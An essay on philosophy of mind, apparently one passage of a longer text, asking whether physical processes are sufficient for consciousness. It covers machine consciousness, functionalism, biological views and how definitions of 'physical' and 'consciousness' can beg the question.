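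Some people who lose their sight through damage to the visual cortex insist that they can still see. Chalmers can answer that something has gone wrong with these patients' thinking, whereas in his thought experiment you would think as well as ever. This distinction is fair and gives us some reason to doubt that the material a system is made of determines whether it is conscious. But his answer is a judgement about what is plausible in a situation unlike any we have observed.

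### Why brain evidence doesn't settle the question

Suppose you had only seen wooden boats. You would know that a hollow wooden hull is sufficient for floating, but not whether a boat needs to be made of wood. You could find out by building a steel hull of the same shape and putting it in the water.

Experiments on neural correlates show that some brain states are lawfully sufficient for experience, but they leave open a similar question about which features of those states are needed. A living brain in such a state has a certain pattern of signals, living cells with their own chemistry, and electrical rhythms that spread across large areas. These features occur together in every brain that anyone has tested. Passing a current through an electrode doesn't separate these features, because the current acts on living neurons surrounded by other living cells.

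Engineers can build something that shares some of the brain's organisation but isn't alive, but we have no agreed way to tell whether it has experiences. Asking a language model wouldn't settle the question, because it has learned from a vast amount of writing by people who describe their feelings. We would expect it to produce similar descriptions whether or not it felt anything.

You can therefore believe that physical processes are sufficient for consciousness in brains and still deny that any computer will be conscious. Even if no computer is ever conscious, that won't show that neurons can't produce consciousness without a soul.

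In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) sort theories of consciousness by the level of description each treats as decisive. Their five levels are a system's behaviour, the computations it performs, the way its physical parts affect one another, its organisation as a living thing, and its relationship with its environment. Theories that require a particular material add a further condition. For today's language models, their illustrative estimates of the probability of consciousness run from below 0.01 to about 0.8. This range shows how much the answer depends on which level you think matters and on how you interpret the evidence about the machine, and they warn that it isn't a measured range.

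### Function, life and rhythms

People who think that function alone is sufficient often hold computational functionalism. Bishop and Nasuto describe this as the view that anything that performs the right computation has a mind, whatever it is made of. They trace it to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who noticed that different machines can run the same program and that creatures with different bodies can share a mental state. An octopus and a human might both be in pain despite having different nervous systems.

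"Function alone" can mean several things. A stored list of the four sums would give the same answers as the half-adder without computing them. A laptop that simulates the half-adder gate by gate performs the same steps, but its physical parts affect one another in a different pattern. A functionalist has to say which of these differences matter. If only behaviour matters, the list is as good as the circuit. If the physical pattern of causes matters, a perfect simulation of a brain might have no experience even though a silicon brain with the right wiring did.

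Others think that only living things can have experiences. Bekkers and Ciaunica argue that a conscious subject must be a living body that continually maintains itself. They use "experience" partly to mean living through events, which they say continues in dreamless sleep and under anaesthesia. A computer doesn't have experience in that sense, but this doesn't show that there is nothing it is like to be one. Bishop and Nasuto, who are physicalists, also think that consciousness depends on metabolism, the chemical activity by which a living thing keeps itself going. They leave open that people could build a conscious machine if it had the right physical organisation and didn't just run a program.

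Everything we confidently regard as conscious is alive, which gives this view some support. But we would expect the same if organisation were all that mattered, because until recently only living things had such complicated organisation. Being alive is not sufficient for consciousness, since a liver maintains itself and few people think it feels anything. Defenders of the view need to explain what metabolism contributes to experience that a machine with an outside power supply would lack.

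In Nautilus' *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn’t Human-Like?* (2026), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith gives a more specific reason to doubt that today's machines are conscious. Brains have rhythmic electrical activity that spreads over large areas, the kind doctors record with electrodes on the scalp. People often leave this out and treat a nervous system as a network of cells that switch one another on and off, which is easy to copy in a computer. Godfrey-Smith points to evidence that the rhythms play a part in sleep and attention, including attention in fruit flies, and he suspects that they are more than a by-product.

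Godfrey-Smith distinguishes having a point of view from feeling anything. He thinks a plant has a sort of point of view because it responds to where water and sunlight are, though it may not feel anything. An industrial robot that senses its surroundings and learns from what it does has the beginnings of a point of view. He thinks language models barely have one, despite their abilities, because they are essentially maps of how people use language.

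His suggestion also affects the story about gradual replacement. A chip that only passed signals to its neighbours would not reproduce the electrical activity that neurons generate together. If this activity influences what neurons do, the chips would have to reproduce it too for you to go on behaving as before. Engineers might be able to build such chips, since the activity is electrical, but they would need to know which rhythms to copy. Strong, regular rhythms also occur under deep anaesthesia and during absence seizures, when people seem to experience little or nothing.

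## How definitions of mind and matter can settle the question in advance

People who think only living things can be conscious and people who think the right computation is enough often disagree about what "consciousness" means. If either side defines the word so that its own view must be true, no discovery about brains or machines could prove that view wrong. Definitions of "mind", "matter" and "physical" can settle the question in advance in the same way.

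### A test for begging the question

Suppose a museum visitor doubts that a painting is by Vermeer. Her friend argues that it is, because every painting in the room is by Vermeer. If his only reason for believing this about the room is that he has judged each painting himself, including this one, he has begged the question. If he read it in the museum's catalogue, he hasn't, even though his argument is the same. The visitor may reject his premise because she thinks the catalogue is out of date, but he has given her some reason to accept it.

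A reader can test an argument by asking why someone who doubts its conclusion should accept the premise it most depends on. If every reason offered for that premise already assumes the conclusion, the argument begs the question. An argument doesn't beg the question just because its premises guarantee its conclusion, which is true of every valid argument, or because the other side rejects one of them.

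The test covers the reasons a doubter has, even if she hasn't thought of them. *On Reasonable Question-Begging Arguments* (2002) criticises a proposal by Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen about people who have independent reasons for a premise but don't use them. For example, the visitor might have the catalogue in her bag but not have opened it. Her friend would then do better to tell her to open it than to repeat his argument.

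You can define a word however you like, but you won't learn much about the thing itself by doing so. If you define a fish as any animal that swims with fins, then whales are fish, but you haven't shown that whales have gills. If you define matter as stuff that can't think, then no matter thinks, but you still have to show that brains consist only of matter in that sense. An argument that relies on a definition should give doubters a reason to believe that the definition fits the thing in dispute. Some definitions need little defense. Searle's critics, for example, mostly accept his definition of a program and attack his other premises.

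The first four definitions in this table tend to count against the claim that physical processes are sufficient for consciousness, and the other four tend to support it.

| Definition | What it decides in advance | What would earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Minds think and take up no space; matter only takes up space | No body thinks | A reason to believe that nothing in space could think |
| Matter is inert | Matter can't produce thought by itself | Evidence that bodies have no powers of their own |
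| The physical is not mental at bottom | If experience is basic, it isn't physical | A reason to draw the line there |
| Consciousness is not structure, function or behaviour | Nothing the brain does could be an experience | An argument that everything the brain does could happen without experience |
| Mental states are whatever fills certain causal roles | Whatever fills the role of pain is pain | A reason to think the role leaves nothing out |
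| Consciousness is a kind of information processing | Anything that does the processing is conscious | An explanation of why that kind is felt |
| The physical is whatever a finished physics mentions | Experience is physical if physicists have to add it | A reason to count anything they add as physical |
| The physical is the general kind that includes tables and experiences | Experience is physical | A reason to think they belong to one kind |

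### Thinking things and inert matter

Descartes held that a mind thinks and takes up no space, while a body takes up space and doesn't think. If we treat these as definitions, a thinking brain is impossible by definition, like a married bachelor. Hobbes agreed that something must be doing the thinking, but said that it could be a body, and that Descartes had assumed the opposite without proving it. Hobbes's own definition of a body allowed this. According to Jessica Wilson's *On Characterizing the Physical* (2005), he took a body to be anything that has volume and exists independently of thought.

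Hobbes was objecting to the second of the *Meditations*, and Descartes replied that he had left the matter open there. Strawson agrees with Descartes about this in *Panpsychism?*, a reply to his own critics. At that stage Descartes knows that he exists but still asks what he is, and allows that he may be nothing more than his body. He tries to prove that he is something else in the Sixth Meditation:

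1. If I can clearly understand one thing without another, God could make the first exist without the second.
2. I can clearly understand myself as a thing that thinks and takes up no space, and my body as a thing that takes up space and doesn't think.
3. So I could exist without my body, and the two of us are different things.

The theologian Antoine Arnauld questioned this with the example of a right-angled triangle. Someone might clearly understand that a triangle has a right angle and still doubt that the square on its longest side equals the sum of the squares on the other two. But it doesn't follow that God could make a right-angled triangle without that property. Similarly, perhaps Descartes could think of himself without a body only because he didn't know enough about himself.

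Descartes answered that he understood the mind as a complete thing, whereas a relation between squares isn't a thing at all. But he could be sure that his understanding left out nothing essential only if he already knew that nothing bodily belonged to his nature. He does try to justify his definition, but he still needs to show, without assuming his conclusion, that his understanding left out nothing essential.

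Cudworth and Clarke also thought that matter was inert. In 1777 the chemist and minister Joseph Priestley replied in *Disquisitions Relating to Matter and Spirit* that real bodies aren't inert. He argued that without a power of attraction, a body's parts wouldn't hold together, so it would have no shape, and that its solidity is a power to repel other bodies. Someone on Clarke's side could keep the word "matter" for something inert, but brains wouldn't be made of it. Priestley added that we find thought only where there is an organised brain, so we should take thought to be a power of the brain. This is a separate argument, based on correlation, and it has the limits of all such arguments.

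Scientists often have to give up definitions like Clarke's. Wilson points out that containing oxygen was once part of the definition of an acid. Then chemists discovered that hydrochloric acid consists only of hydrogen and chlorine, and they still counted it as an acid. Materialists used to define matter as extended, impenetrable and conserved, but the particles that physicists now study have few of these features. Strawson credits Kant with observing that we assume, but don't know, that mind and body are different in kind.

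### What "physical" means

Since the old definitions of matter failed, many philosophers have left it to physicists to say what is physical. Davies (2023) notes that dualists, panpsychists and neutral monists all define their views partly by contrast with physicalism, so the meaning of "physical" matters to them too. The philosopher Carl Hempel saw a difficulty with relying on physics, which people now call Hempel's dilemma:

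- If "physical" means what today's physics describes, physicalism is almost certainly false, because today's physics is incomplete and partly wrong.
- If it means what a finished physics will describe, nobody knows what physicalism says, because nobody knows what that physics will contain.

Andrew Melnyk, whose view Wilson discusses, defines the physical by today's physics. He thinks physicalists can treat their view as scientists treat their best current hypothesis, which may well be false but is more likely to be true than any rival yet proposed. That attitude to a hypothesis is sensible, but the definition makes physicalism depend on the wrong discoveries. If physicists found a new particle, physicalism would turn out to have been false, even if the particle had nothing to do with pain.

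Defining "physical" as whatever appears in a finished physics causes the opposite problem. Suppose physicists one day add a basic law linking brain states to experiences, as the dualist expected. Under this definition, the law would be part of the physical truth, which would then be metaphysically sufficient for experience. The dualist would count as a physicalist without having changed her mind.

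Noam Chomsky suggested that defining "physical" in this way makes physicalism trivial, because physicists would eventually absorb anything they couldn't otherwise explain. Wilson disagrees. Physicists study things that are basic, at least for their purposes, and they wouldn't take in something complicated just because it was puzzling. They did take in electricity and magnetism, but these already seemed as basic as anything else in physics. She is more worried that physicists might one day posit conscious particles. On her definition, something is physical only if it meets two conditions:

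1. Current or future physics describes it, at least approximately.
2. It isn't fundamentally mental, which means that it neither has a mind of its own nor gives one to anything else.

In *The body problem*, Montero (1999) suggests that for now we should stop asking whether the mind is physical and ask instead whether the mental is fundamentally non-mental. In Closer To Truth's *Montero's Incomplete Post-Physicalism*, she describes the problem as finding a place for minds in a world that is entirely non-mental at its most fundamental level. Wilson prefers to keep the reference to physics because it gives us a more concrete idea of what we are talking about.

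Wilson and Montero intend "not mental at bottom" to exclude minds only from the basic ingredients, not from the things those ingredients make up, so the phrase does not rule out physical minds. Wilson quotes the philosopher Richard Boyd, who said that pains are quite different from earthquakes because their matter is arranged differently. An objector needs another premise, such as Clarke's same-kind premise, to get from "no basic physical thing is mental" to "nothing physical is mental".

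Wilson admits that her second condition doesn't simply follow from the concept of the physical. She defends it by arguing that the concept's purpose is to state the mind–body problem and distinguish the different answers to it. Without the condition, Strawson's panpsychism would count as physicalism. She also thinks the problem would disappear, because a brain could get its mind from the minds of its particles much as it gets its mass from their masses. This last claim goes too far, since nobody knows how small experiences could add up to a larger one. But her main reason is a good one for using the word "physical" her way, and this usage leaves open whether experience is in fact basic.

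People can also easily confuse what physics has words for with what physical facts settle. Physics has no term for a traffic jam, but the positions and speeds of enough particles would settle whether there was one. *The mind-brain relationship and the perspective of meaning* (2024) defines physicalism as the view that everything can be described, at least in principle, within the physical sciences and obeys physical laws, and argues against physicalism in that sense. Strawson says that physics can't capture the whole nature of experience, partly because it contains no terms for experience. But the lack of a term for pain doesn't show that physical facts fail to settle whether someone is in pain, so the objector needs a further argument for that.

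Strawson's own definition counts experience as physical from the start. He points to tables, chairs and experiences, and says that the physical is whatever general kind of thing they all are. He compares "physical" with "gold", a word people could apply to samples long before they knew what gold was. He accepts that his definition makes "physical" empty in a sense, because it covers everything concrete in our universe.

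Defining a word by pointing at samples works only if the samples belong together. People used "jade" for centuries before a chemist found that it covered two different minerals. A dualist thinks that tables and experiences also differ in kind, and pointing at both gives her no reason to change her mind. But Strawson says that his argument is for people who already accept physicalism, and is meant to show them what else they have to accept. It doesn't beg the question against them, but nobody can use it to show that physicalism is true.

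### Defining consciousness by what it does, or by what it isn't

David Armstrong and David Lewis defined mental states by their typical causes and effects. Lewis compared them with a combination lock. Being unlocked is whatever state the right combination puts the lock in and lets it open when you pull. In one kind of lock, that state turns out to be a row of slots lining up. He argued in the same way about the mind:

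1. Pain is whatever state fills a certain causal role, such as being caused by injury and making you try to stop it.
2. A certain brain state fills that role.
3. So pain is that brain state.

The definition in step 1 doesn't settle the matter by itself. Armstrong stressed that something non-physical could have filled the role, so step 2 depends on what scientists find. But step 1 does decide in advance that whatever fills the role is the pain. Lewis doesn't simply beg the question, because he supported step 1 by appealing to what everyone knows about pain. But everyone also knows that pain hurts, and a doubter will ask why hurting should be part of the role.

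Lewis later imagined a difficult case for the definition, a madman who feels pain when he exercises on an empty stomach. The pain turns his mind to mathematics and makes him snap his fingers, and he has no wish to be rid of it. Lewis thought such a man was possible, so he said that a state is pain if it fills the role in most members of a population, even if it doesn't in this man. The madman can then be in pain, but whether he feels pain depends partly on what goes on in other people. A functionalist can accept that consequence, but it isn't something everyone already knows about pain.

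Others define consciousness as a kind of information processing, but they then have to specify which kind. Bekkers and Ciaunica say that an avalanche processes information too, since mass, speed and friction determine where the snow comes to rest. Hardcastle points out that much of the processing in our own brains is unconscious. For example, a word that flashes by too quickly for you to see can still affect what you do. If a scientist found a kind of processing that accompanied experience in every case she could check, she could define consciousness as that kind of processing. But the definition wouldn't explain why the processing is felt, or show that a machine doing it would feel anything.

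*Consciousness as a State of Matter* (2014) openly assumes that consciousness is a property of certain physical systems, with no non-physical ingredient. Exploring where that assumption leads doesn't beg the question, but citing the resulting theory as proof that consciousness is physical would.

Integrated information theorists start from experience instead. According to *Only what exists can cause* (2022), they use introspection and reasoning to identify the essential properties of experience, which they call axioms. They then turn each axiom into a requirement on the physical thing responsible for the experience. These requirements may be uncertain even if the axioms are certain. For example, even if your experience is unified, we need a further premise to conclude that the neurons responsible for it must be unified in a matching way. A dualist who thinks a basic law links neurons to experience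 has no obvious reason to accept that premise, since such a law could link two very different things.

Bekkers and Ciaunica define consciousness as something other than structure, function or behaviour, on the grounds that physics describes how things affect one another, whereas an experience is what something is in itself. They also report the complaint that identity theorists redefine the problem away by declaring a feeling and a brain process to be the same thing. A physicalist can make the same complaint about declaring them different. To justify their definition, Bekkers and Ciaunica would need something like the zombie argument, which at least gives undecided people a reason to think that structure and function could exist without experience.

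They also say that if a non-living machine had felt states, these would be so unlike ours that we would need another word for them. But using another word wouldn't change whether the machine suffered.

### When each side demands an account in its own terms

In a footnote, Strawson describes how arguments with people who deny that experience exists tend to end. They complain that nobody can say what experience is without begging the question. He replies that they beg the question themselves by insisting on an account that doesn't beg it *in their terms*. If they ask what experience is, he answers with a line usually credited to Louis Armstrong: "If you gotta ask, you ain't never gonna get to know".

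Strawson adds that an idealist could turn the deniers' complaint against physicalists. Physicalists assume that we can describe the physical world only in non-mental terms, and an idealist has no reason to agree. He thinks such an exchange shows that "we have reached the end of argument".

Hardcastle's stand-off with the sceptics is similar, since each side can say that the other is conceptually confused. Like Strawson, she reasons from materialism, but she concludes that consciousness is a brain process, while he concludes that matter must have involved experience from the start. Because both arguments assume materialism, they give a dualist no reason to accept either conclusion.

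Illusionists also accuse their opponents of begging the question. Opponents often say that illusionism denies the very thing it should explain. Frankish (2016) replies in *Not Disillusioned* that this objection assumes experience really has the special quality it seems to have, which is the point in dispute.

Strawson is right that people can believe in pain without first defining it in functional terms. But it is still fair to ask him for some description of the dispute that both sides can use.

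### Defining consciousness by examples

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel offers a definition of consciousness in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* (2016), after rejecting three more familiar kinds. Breaking consciousness down into simpler concepts begs the question against researchers who would reject the breakdown. Defining it by its causal role runs into disagreement about what role it has, if any. And if you use another phrase for it, such as Nagel's "what it is like", people can have the same doubts about the new phrase.

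Schwitzgebel recommends defining it by examples instead. You could teach someone the word "furniture" by saying that it covers tables, chairs, desks and lamps, but not doors, sinks or vacuum cleaners. His examples for consciousness include:

- Conscious: the taste of a drink, a tune you imagine, sudden fear on the road, a dream.
- Not conscious: the growth of your fingernails, the absorption of fat in your gut, your knowledge that six times four is twenty-four when you aren't thinking about it.

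Consciousness is then the most obvious feature that the conscious examples share and the others lack. Schwitzgebel leaves out disputed cases, such as whether you feel your shoes when you aren't attending to them, or whether snails feel anything. He says the definition would fail if the conscious examples had nothing important in common, or if more than one feature were equally obvious.

Experiences could share such a feature even if people can't say what it is. *A dialogue with Ordinary Person Keith*, by Downes, summarises a dialogue by Frankish in which people can't say what their experiences have in common. For them, seeing blue is just seeing blue, and feeling pain is just feeling pain. One might therefore doubt that there is any such feature. But most of us couldn't say what all furniture has in common either, and we can still tell that a chair is furniture and a sink isn't.

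Schwitzgebel also wants a definition that lets us wonder, at least for a moment, how consciousness is related to the brain. He compares this with wondering whether the curve y = x² − 2x + 2 crosses the horizontal axis. You can wonder about that until you rewrite the equation as y = (x − 1)² + 1, which shows that y is never less than 1 and the curve can't cross the axis. In the same way, you can wonder whether a certain brain state could occur without pain even if that is impossible. A definition that leaves the question open therefore gives no support to dualism.

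We could also define "physical" by examples, such as mass, charge, rocks and rivers. Wilson reports that a common objection to such definitions is that the basic parts of a rock might turn out to be mental. Leaving this possibility open is a drawback if you want "physicalism" to exclude panpsychism, but it helps if you want to ask whether physical processes are sufficient for consciousness without assuming an answer, because whether rocks have mental parts is one of the things in dispute.

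Frankish accepts Schwitzgebel's definition and thinks it picks out what theories of consciousness should explain, but he objects that it assumes too little to count against illusionism. An illusionist can agree that pains and dreams share an obvious feature. She can say that this feature consists in having properties that dispose us to judge, wrongly, that pains and dreams have a special quality.

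Schwitzgebel says this isn't the feature he means. Snails presumably don't make judgements about their experiences, and we can still wonder whether they have any. Frankish can answer that he is proposing a theory of what the examples share, not a new meaning for the word. If so, he is right that the definition doesn't refute him. But his theory seems to imply that snails have no experiences, and he would have to argue for that like any other claim about snails.
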